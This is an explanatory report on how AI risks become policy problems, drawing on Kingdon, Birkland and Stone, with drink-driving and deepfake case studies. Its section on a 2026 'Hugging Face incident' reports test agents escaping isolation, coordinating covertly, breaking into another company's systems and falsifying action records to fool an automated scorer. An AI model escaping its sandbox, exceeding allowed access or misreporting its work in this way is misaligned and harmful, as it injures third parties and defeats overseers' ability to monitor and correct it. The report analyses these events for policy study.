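# How policy problems are defined, and why governments act on some AI risks and not others

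## How a condition becomes a policy problem

Problem definition is the process by which people come to see a bad situation as something government should deal with, and settle what it consists of, what causes it, whom it harms and who should fix it. Political scientists and sociologists have studied this process since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly through cases such as road deaths, smoking and climate change. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have treated its risks very unevenly, imposing criminal penalties in response to some and producing little beyond speeches and reports on others. The size of the danger cannot fully explain this difference, since problems do not get attention simply because people think they are important, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note in their review of research on agendas.

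### Conditions and problems

Political scientists call a harm that people regret but do not expect government to change a condition. A condition becomes a policy problem once people believe that government should do something about it, even if the harm has not grown. The distinction comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) builds on his statement that conditions become problems "when we come to believe that we should do something about them".

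Drink-driving in the United States is a good example of a condition becoming a policy problem, partly because it was illegal for decades before people campaigned against it. According to *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (Voas and Fell, 2011), scientists published a first report on drinking by drivers of "motorized wagons" in 1904, and New York passed the first law against driving while intoxicated in 1910. For the next seventy years, most people put up with drink-driving. In 1980, citizens' groups led by Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) began to campaign. News coverage rose, and the number of drink-driving bills in state legislatures increased fivefold. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, a review from the 1990s, reports that states had passed more than 2,000 laws since 1982.

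In *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, Ross (1997) describes the change in the early 1980s as one "not in fundamental facts and statistics but in their social interpretation". Before MADD, a circle of officials and researchers already believed that government should act. In the late 1960s the federal Highway Safety Bureau issued a report on alcohol and road safety, and Washington then paid for 35 local projects against drink-driving (Voas and Fisher, 2001, *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*). MADD spread the belief to voters and legislators. A summary of research on MADD by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on communication and development, therefore goes too far in claiming that hardly anyone had identified drink-driving as a major social problem before MADD arrived.

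In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, an early attempt to apply this literature to AI, Perry and Uuk (2019) name three requirements for a policy problem: the public finds the situation intolerable, government can do something about it, and people generally accept that government may legitimately work on it. Tobacco shows how much legitimacy can matter. Cairney and Zahariadis write that over five decades governments have understood tobacco as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, a harmful substance that adults are free to use, a product to regulate, and part of a public health epidemic. While smoking was mainly described as a free choice, a smoker's illness was considered a private misfortune. Much of the argument for regulation consisted of replacing that description.

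### Where the idea came from

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider supplied the starting point in a presidential address to his profession, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He argued that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, of which only a few become significant. Which ones do depends heavily on their scope, meaning who takes part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. So the side that is winning a private dispute has reason to keep it private, and the losing side has reason to appeal to public authority. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", because whoever decides what politics is about also decides which conflicts count. He also noted that one quiet way to stop a conflict from growing is to create no public agency with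 the power to do anything about it.

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield's *The culture of public problems* (1981) uses the case of drinking and driving to develop its central idea, problem ownership. A group owns a problem when it has the power to shape how the public understands it, as doctors do with disease and Mothers Against Drunk Driving did with drink-driving after 1980. Gusfield separated ownership from causal responsibility, which concerns what brought the harm about, and from political responsibility, which concerns who has the duty to do something about it. A government may have political responsibility for a harm it did not cause, such as a flood.

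In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon asked why governments take up an idea when they do. In this literature, an agenda is the short list of problems officials are seriously considering at a given time. Kingdon described three streams that run through government in parallel: problems, policy proposals and politics. An issue has its best chance when someone joins all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that the framework suits situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

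Knaggård argues that somebody has to interpret statistics, accidents and reports on existing programmes before a problem emerges from them, a step that Kingdon's account seems to leave out. She calls that person a knowledge broker. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close links to the Social Democratic government, was a very effective broker in Swedish climate politics. Knaggård attributes such success to access, credibility and persistence at least as much as to the quality of the knowledge.

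Deborah Stone added in a 1989 article that people fight over problems largely by telling competing stories about their causes. In the 1990s, David Rochefort and Roger Cobb combined these ideas in an edited book on the politics of problem definition, with case studies ranging from AIDS to sexual harassment.

### Notice, cause, blame, mandate, tool

Five mechanisms recur across these works, and drink-driving illustrates all of them. Officials first have to notice a harm, through regular counts of deaths, a shocking event or a warning. They also need an explanation of its cause. Gusfield was sceptical of the usual explanation of drink-driving. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appraisal of his book, describes his target as a "drama of individualism" centred on the "killer drunk", in which accidents come from a motorist's moral failings and never from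 roads or social institutions. A society could instead have asked why people could only get home from a bar by car.

An account of the cause usually also assigns blame. If the "killer drunk" is seen as the cause of a crash, road builders and the drinks trade are not held responsible. The next step is the mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that law gives to an agency. In the case of drink-driving, Congress created a federal highway safety agency in 1966 and gave it money and technical staff. Other venues (institutions with authority to decide an issue) also played a part, especially the state legislatures and the courts.

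Finally, government needs a tool. The early American laws were hard to apply because police officers had to describe a driver's behaviour to a court in vague terms. Scientists then learned to measure alcohol in blood and breath, legislatures set numerical limits, and by the 1970s officers had accurate handheld testers. But police powers to use these testers differ between countries. Australian police stop motorists at random and test every one. In the United States, Voas and Fell explain, constitutional limits on searches mean officers need some sign of impairment before testing a driver, and those at checkpoints miss about half of the drivers over the limit.

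Real cases do not always follow this order. Scandinavian countries, for example, set blood alcohol limits long before there was good evidence on how moderate drinking affected crashes, according to Allsop (2020), in *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*. A 1964 field study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, provided that evidence, showing that the risk of a collision nearly doubled at 0.8 to 1.0 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. Within a few years, much of Europe and North America had copied the Scandinavian limits. Wide social disapproval of drink-driving developed afterwards, over decades of public information. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, noted that a single piece of research rarely sways a major decision, and that when it does, the source is usually one that all sides respect.

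Sabatier's larger complaint was that the textbook sequence of policy stages, from agenda-setting through adoption to evaluation, is not a causal theory, because it lists the steps without explaining what moves an issue from one to the next. Perry and Uuk's essay on AI follows that sequence and has the same weakness. Kingdon had already abandoned a fixed order. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his approach to an older model of organisations, the "garbage can", in which problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision exist separately and combine in unpredictable ways. Officials may favour a solution for years before a suitable problem turns up. The five mechanisms are therefore better read as conditions that help an issue along, any of which may be missing, than as steps in a fixed order.

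### The AI risks compared

AI as a whole is too broad to be one policy problem. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, analysed 6,421 statements on AI by German parties, interest groups, experts and officials. Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy, and paid less attention to consumer protection, labour and education. Ministries made little effort to connect AI to anything outside their own fields. Under such conditions government is more likely to take up a particular harm than "AI". Seven harms make a useful comparison:

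- Sexual deepfakes are AI-made images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent.
- Discrimination by algorithms occurs when software that helps to decide on jobs, loans, housing or benefits treats some groups unfairly.
- Chatbot harm to children includes sexual conversations with minors, encouragement of self-harm, and emotional dependence on a machine.
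- Biological and chemical misuse means using an AI system to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or poison.
- Cyber misuse means using an AI system to break into computers, steal data or disable services.
- Job loss occurs when employers have AI do work that people used to do, and lay workers off or stop hiring.
- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, though specialists dispute what should count as an instance.

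Sexual deepfakes and the biological, chemical and cyber cases are misuse risks, in which people knowingly use an AI system for a harmful purpose. An employer who buys a biased hiring program or replaces a clerk with AI usually has no such purpose, and in loss of control the danger comes from the system's own behavior.

The evidence for these risks also differs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes AI-made intimate imagery as a well-documented harm on which systematic data are still scarce. For biological weapons, it relies largely on tests done before models are released. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The 2025 edition also covered bias, but the 2026 edition left it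 out because it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. That choice plays a small part in defining the problem, since it influences which harms officials see together in one document.

### Measuring how far government has gone

This report compares the seven risks by their traction, a measure of what government has done about each one, scored from 0 to 5.

| Step | Name | What has happened | Example |
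|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | No official document or speech names the risk | Most grievances in any society |
| 1 | Official mention | Officials name the risk in a report, speech or declaration | The late-1960s federal report on alcohol and road safety |
| 2 | Body or budget | Government assigns an office, staff or money to the risk | Federal money for 35 local drink-driving projects |
| 3 | Voluntary commitment | Companies promise to act, with no legal penalty if they fail | AI companies' published safety frameworks |
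| 4 | Binding duty | Law requires or forbids something | New York's drink-driving law of 1910 |
| 5 | Enforcement | Officials apply the law to actual cases | Police checkpoints and licence suspensions |

A risk's score in a country is the highest step its government has reached on that risk. The scale only ranks the steps, so the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5. A government can also skip steps. New York, for example, had a binding law more than half a century before a federal highway safety agency existed.

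Binding duty and enforcement should be separate steps because a law can go unenforced. Voas and Fell found that police ran sobriety checkpoints at least once a month in only 24 states and the District of Columbia. Voas and Fisher report that courts frequently failed to impose the full licence suspension the law provided, and that as many as 75 percent of suspended drivers kept driving. A high score also does not prove that the harm has shrunk. The alcohol-related share of American road deaths fell from 57 to 38 percent over two decades in which drink-driving laws multiplied, but Voas and Fisher caution that nobody fully understands why. They also found little evidence that jail sentences stop offenders from reoffending.

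A problem's traction is separate from its place on the agenda, because the scale measures action, not attention. American drink-driving in the 1950s got little attention but scored high. The opposite is also common, and people can talk about a problem for years while it stays at step 1. Schattschneider observed that the frustrations of big-city life rarely led to effective government action, because no institution had authority over a whole metropolitan area.

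Some AI risks have been in a similar position. At a 2023 summit on AI at Bletchley Park in England, governments issued a declaration that singled out misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity as risks of the most advanced AI. Yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

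## How governments come to notice a risk: indicators, events and warnings

Officials have time for only a few of the harms around them, and they have to notice a risk before they can treat it as a policy problem. Kingdon studied how this happens through 247 interviews in Washington between 1976 and 1979, mostly with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three ways officials notice a condition: through indicators, focusing events, and feedback from existing government programmes.

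### Indicators and feedback

An indicator is a regular measure by which officials judge the size of a problem, such as a death rate. Most indicators change slowly. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives two American examples. Doctors began to report more deaths from opioid addiction in the early 2000s, and financial measures worsened around the banking crisis later that decade. Officials paid attention to both, and Congress went on to regulate the banks. Many other statistical changes get no response. The chapter's explanation, taken from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, is that interest groups and agencies use the numbers to promote policies they already favour.

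For AI, the closest thing to a death rate is a count of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that its editors compile largely from news reports, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. This is weak evidence about how much harm AI does. The count does not adjust for the growth in AI use between the two years. Fatal and embarrassing incidents count equally, and a single entry can cover one victim or thousands. The database also includes only harms that someone has made public. A job applicant rejected by a biased program usually never finds out why, a firm that stops hiring clerks may not announce it, and failures inside AI companies may go undisclosed.

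Job loss is unusual among AI risks because governments already publish a monthly indicator of it, the unemployment rate, which politicians watch closely. But the rate doesn't measure why people are out of work, so a rise or fall in it is not enough to tell whether AI contributed.

Officials get feedback through audits, complaints, court cases and letters from constituents. One example is the finding that American checkpoints miss about half of the drivers over the alcohol limit. Most feedback concerns risks that government has already acted on. An agency that enforces a law against job discrimination will receive complaints, some of which may involve hiring software. A risk at step 0 or 1 on the traction scale generates hardly any feedback, because there is no programme to complain about.

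### Policy windows

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying attention to, from the shorter decision agenda, the subjects they are about to decide on. A dramatic problem or a change of government can be enough to put a subject on the governmental agenda. The subject usually reaches the decision agenda only when his three streams of problems, proposals and politics come together.

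Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Some windows open on schedule, for instance when a law is due for renewal, and others open without warning. They tend to close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, give up after failing to get action, or leave office. There is seldom time to design a proposal once a window has opened, so specialists do this work beforehand, circulating drafts and dropping those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians or the public. Kingdon called the people who invest their time and reputation in such proposals "policy entrepreneurs".

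### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even an official's own experience. He pointed out that a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could test it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition in full, and it has five parts:

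- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- People can reasonably define it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of harm in the future.
- Its actual or potential harms fall, or could fall, on a definable geographical area or community of interest.
- Policy makers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

Birkland used the term *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Part of his definition is that the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. This matters because officials and companies that learn of a harm early can agree on an explanation, or keep the matter quiet, before anyone else gets involved. A tanker running aground in public view immediately widens what Schattschneider called the scope of conflict, meaning the range of people involved in a dispute.

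Birkland compared American hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they changed policy mainly where an organised community already had proposals. Seismologists and engineers formed such a community, and after an earthquake they pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly debated relief. DeLeo and colleagues recount that the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock over legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland later found that many of the aviation security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been under discussion since earlier disasters, including the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103.

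Opposing organised groups can also block each other. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but rarely change the law. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that on divisive subjects like this, rival camps fill the debate with their own definitions of the problem, partly to leave less room for the other side. They also cite research in which single events seldom opened a policy window, and change came only as experience of the same problem accumulated. A law passed after a disaster is poor evidence that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

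### Why attention fades

The American economist Anthony Downs introduced the issue-attention cycle in his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology" to describe how public attention to a problem usually rises and falls. At the start, a harm may already be serious, but only experts and a few interest groups care about it. Then a dramatic event leads to "alarmed discovery" and optimism that society can solve the problem quickly. People then begin to see what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Interest declines as they become discouraged, bored or worried about the expense, and another subject takes over. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

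Downs expected this cycle only for problems that most people do not suffer from, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold public attention. Many AI risks meet at least the first two conditions, since few people have been victims and many use or profit from the systems. His theory leaves some room for lasting change, because agencies and programmes created at the height of public concern often outlive it. Birkland put more weight on this possibility, which the *Exxon Valdez* law appears to illustrate.

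### Harms that have not happened yet

When a tanker runs aground, officials can see the damage, but some of the most serious AI risks consist mainly of forecasts. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, the political scientist Rob DeLeo studies how American government handles problems of this kind, including pandemic flu, nanotechnology and climate change. Forecasts, early signs and near misses have to draw officials' attention to such problems, in the way that visible damage does for other problems.

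Of the three, avian flu prompted the quickest action. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed fewer than a hundred people worldwide by then, none of them in the United States. Congress granted about half the money before the end of the year. Health authorities gave officials a steady supply of indicators by reporting new infections in birds and people country by country, and officials could point to the 1918 pandemic as an example of what might follow.

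Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, had no such record. Scientists worried that some of the new particles might be toxic, but they had no count of victims to report. The main federal law, passed in 2003, mostly funded research and development, with a smaller part of the programme for studying social and environmental effects.

Climate change had excellent indicators, but they were not enough to get a bill limiting emissions through the US Congress. Scientists had decades of temperature and carbon dioxide measurements when the House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have imposed immediate costs on large industries in return for benefits mostly decades away. The comparison with flu suggests that good measurements help most when the precaution is cheap and threatens no powerful industry.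 A vaccine stockpile meets those conditions much more easily than a cap on emissions.

Birkland had set a flu pandemic apart from the disasters in his theory because people could see it coming. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the distinction is a little less clear when cases accumulate very fast, as in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, because a rising indicator can then reach the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. They tested the idea on COVID-19, using mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on the media and congressional agendas, but it did not meet Birkland's definition, since experts had expected something like it and the harm was not confined to one place. It had also produced little learning yet that governments could apply to the next hazard, although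 the study could cover only the pandemic's first year.

### The Hugging Face incident

A near miss involving AI happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had left off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Without being told to, the agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. All accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but they differ on what the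 agents were looking for.

Signs appeared well before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on an internal service on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity knocked the internal service offline on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

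The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Several people at OpenAI had seen an indicator, but nobody had acted as Knaggård's knowledge broker and explained its meaning to those in charge. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the monitoring system it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

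The agents got out again on 8 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (reproduced in part in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Neither company said how many agents were involved in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers whom OpenAI let in to investigate, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

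The intrusion was serious for Hugging Face but did little harm to others. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production computing units, which process users' datasets. They also obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one, and had not altered any public model or dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers, but it shut down the research model and paused some training. Its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold in late August.

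The public learned all this in instalments:

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems. The company did not know whose model it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible. |
| Late July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline of the attack. |
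| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had coordinated through a message board, and the events leading up to the attack had begun in May. |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues separately | A 37-page technical report and an independent study of the agents' behaviour. |

OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, *Fortune*). On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about strange activity on its internal network, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had left behind.

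### Does the incident fit Birkland's definition?

The incident was sudden for Hugging Face and the public, but much less so for OpenAI, whose staff had watched agents get around restrictions since May. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as matching a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". When specialists have predicted a harm, an organisation cannot easily escape some of the blame by presenting it as unforeseeable.

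The Hugging Face breach was certainly rare. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it was possibly the first of its kind. Such incidents may not stay rare. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI expects AI attacks to become more common. If they do, each one will be a weaker focusing event, and together they will begin to form an indicator.

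The incident meets Birkland's harm criterion mostly because of the future dangers it revealed. In July the company presented it mainly as a cybersecurity problem, but its August summary described it as evidence that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Either description meets the criterion, but the problem would go to different officials depending on which one was used.

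The harm fell on a definable community, but it was small and showed little wish to mobilise. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. Once OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the two companies investigated together. Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a conflict has every reason to appeal to public authority. That side was missing at first, although lawsuits and liability bills came later. Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If he is right, the attention an event draws depends heavily on who did the harm and to whom.

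The last part of the definition, simultaneous knowledge, fits least well. The public and most policy makers did learn of the break-in at about the same time, on 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July. It was unclear whether the FBI knew any earlier, and the bureau declined to comment to Forlini (2026) for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But the details that made the incident more than an ordinary hack, including the message board and the missed warnings, came out over the following five weeks, mainly from the company responsible. That company had more control over when the public learned these details than an oil company has over when the public sees a spill.

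The incident was a potential focusing event, but the victim was forgiving and the facts came out slowly, largely under OpenAI's control, which made it less likely to draw government attention.

### A resignation as an event

Lawmakers reacted when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. A resignation does no direct harm, so under Birkland's definition it can count only as an event that reveals the possibility of future harm, and only to people who trust the person resigning. Outsiders could examine Hugging Face's logs, but a departing employee mostly offers a judgment that colleagues may dispute. A resignation is closer to what Kingdon meant by a symbol that catches on.

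The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, set a precedent in May 2023 when he left Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Departures like this give politicians an occasion to speak, but they leave no damage to investigate and no victims to keep up the pressure, so their effect probably depends more than usual on whether someone has a proposal ready.

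### Do warning shots lead to regulation?

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger without doing all the damage that danger could cause. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face incident. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". People have long disagreed about whether governments respond to such events with regulation.

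A near miss has led to strict regulation before, which is somewhat encouraging. In 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, had almost gone on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Few American children were affected, yet within months Congress passed the strictest drug law in the country's history up to then. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug legislation since 1959, at first because he was concerned about prices. The new law's best-known requirement was that companies prove their drugs effective, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The law is a good example of Kingdon's idea that a proposal can exist before the problem that gets it passed.

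The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, and most studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Regulators still tightened the rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own safety institute within the year.

The best-known sceptic of warning shots is Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much" (2022), he considered the response to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments could not agree even then to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and has few powerful defenders, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI, which has many. School shootings also show that repeated, horrifying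 events can leave policy almost unchanged.

COVID-19 is a less decisive test than it looks. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was never as clear a warning about laboratory research as thalidomide was about drug approval. In May 2025, President Donald Trump also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so American policy did eventually change. Soares can fairly reply that this took five years and bound one country, while he was asking about coordination between many.

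Both sides choose their cases after the fact, so it is hard to work out from their examples how often warning shots succeed. Birkland's method of comparing all the events in a field is sounder. Still, in the successful cases, drugs and nuclear power, a federal regulator already had authority over the companies concerned, and the danger pointed fairly directly to a change in its rules. School shootings and COVID-19 mostly lacked these conditions. The Hugging Face incident was a clear enough warning, but the United States had no comparable regulator for advanced AI to respond to it.

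Governments also cannot respond to a warning shot that nobody detects. Hugging Face caught this one with its own monitoring, and investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards. But the agents had been working on ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they believed the automated scorer would check those records, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. More capable agents may leave less evidence, so waiting for a clearer warning could be a mistake.

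## Causal stories: what is said to have produced the harm

After officials notice a harm, they need an account of what caused it, and their response depends heavily on which account they accept. The American political scientist Deborah Stone set out the standard theory of this step in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argued that people put up with a difficulty as long as they attribute it to nature, accident or fate. It becomes a political problem when someone persuades them that human beings caused it and could act differently. Stone called such an account a causal story, a term that does not imply the account is false. The facts usually leave room for several accounts, and people choose among them partly because of the government action each one would support.

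### Four kinds of cause

Stone classified causes by asking whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended its consequences. The examples in this table are hers.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | *Intentional cause:* assault, oppression, conspiracies and programmes that work | *Inadvertent cause:* unforeseen side effects, neglect, carelessness, omission |
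| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical cause:* trained animals, brainwashed people, machines that do what their makers want | *Accidental cause:* weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with a result the person did not want. Stone used explanations of poverty to show how it differs from an intentional cause. Some people say the poor do not realise how much schooling or saving would help them, a story of inadvertence, while others say the poor prefer welfare to work, a story of intent. Both stories blame the poor, but they lead to different policies, such as advice for the first and benefit cuts for the second.

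Mechanical causes are the hardest to grasp. Something with no will of its own carries out a human purpose, so the person behind it is indirectly responsible. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes a later work by Stone on things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". The chapter's example is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent in 2018, which fits the definition badly because nobody had designed the system to frighten people. A human error caused the alert, and officials blamed a flaw in the system for the slow correction.

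*Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) lists Australia's Robodebt scheme among the widely cited failures of automated decisions in government. The software, working as officials had designed it, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and the government used these estimates to unlawfully demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people.

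Much of politics consists of trying to move a harm from one causal category to another. Stone pointed out that several famous books did this. Crystal Eastman's *Work Accidents and the Law* (1910) traced many factory injuries, usually blamed on careless workers, to employers who would not pay for safe conditions. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attributed the loss of wildlife to pesticides. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) shifted the blame for car crashes from reckless drivers to manufacturers who had economised on safe design.

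Stone thought accident and intent were the strongest positions, because calling a harm an accident excuses everybody, while calling it intentional condemns somebody. Inadvertence and mechanical cause are fallbacks. A company that can no longer call a harm an accident will usually say it could not have known. Its critics may answer that it took a calculated risk, meaning it knew its product would hurt some people and sold it anyway. That answer describes the harm as closer to intentional than inadvertent.

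### What a causal story does

Stone listed four things a causal story does in politics, and drink-driving illustrates them all. One is to defend or challenge the existing order, as the story of the "killer drunk" protected the drinks trade. Another is to assign responsibility, so that someone has to stop, change, pay or go to prison.

A causal story also gives certain people the authority to fix the problem. Police and judges get that authority if crashes are blamed on drivers' morals, and engineers get it if crashes are blamed on roads. A causal story can also turn people who have suffered separately into allies. Parents who had lost children in unrelated crashes could each see their loss as a private tragedy until Mothers Against Drunk Driving told them that the deaths had a common cause.

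Stone did not expect the most accurate story to win. She thought a story did best when its promoters were prominent and had access to the media, when it suited widely held values and the national mood, and when acting on it would not require a radical redistribution of power or wealth.

The dominant causal story does not always determine policy. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's types of causal story to decades of measles reporting in two newspapers. Soon after the vaccine arrived, journalists treated measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed parents who did not know the vaccine's value and politicians who did not realise that budget cuts would spread disease. Finally, they blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. The study describes these stories as increasingly conservative, yet policy moved in a liberal direction, with a larger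 federal role and wider powers to require vaccination. The mismatch is only partial, since compulsory vaccination is a natural response to wilful refusal, but the newspaper stories alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the federal expansion.

### Why complex causes do badly

Many harms have no single cause. Stone drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) explained how small failures in a system such as a nuclear plant can combine in ways no operator could foresee. Other harms come from the habits of large institutions, or from choices made long ago that later choices have reinforced.

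Explanations that name many causes may well be true, but Stone thought they were of little use in politics, because they identify nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. In practice they work much like calling the harm an accident, since a harm that everyone helped to cause seems to be nobody's fault. She saw this as a constant source of tension between social scientists, who tend to find many causes, and politicians, who need one they can act on.

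Job losses are hard to attribute to AI. A firm that leaves a post empty may be responding to new software, high interest rates and weak sales at once, and even its managers may not know which mattered most. This makes it hard to write a law against such decisions or to identify the people they harm.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are close to the opposite case. In October 2023, a boy at a Texas high school used an app to make fake nude pictures of several girls, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and shared them on Snapchat. Some stayed up for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. The boy acted intentionally, his victims were identifiable, and almost nobody would defend what he did.

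Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Berry campaigned for it, and so did Melania Trump after her husband returned to office. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, the House of Representatives passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, real or AI-made intimate images of a person without consent. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An Ohio man became the first person convicted under the act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. His conviction puts the United States at step 5, enforcement, on this report's traction scale.

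Civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the removal rule to take down lawful material. Their objection did not stop the bill, partly because they had no rival account of what caused the harm.

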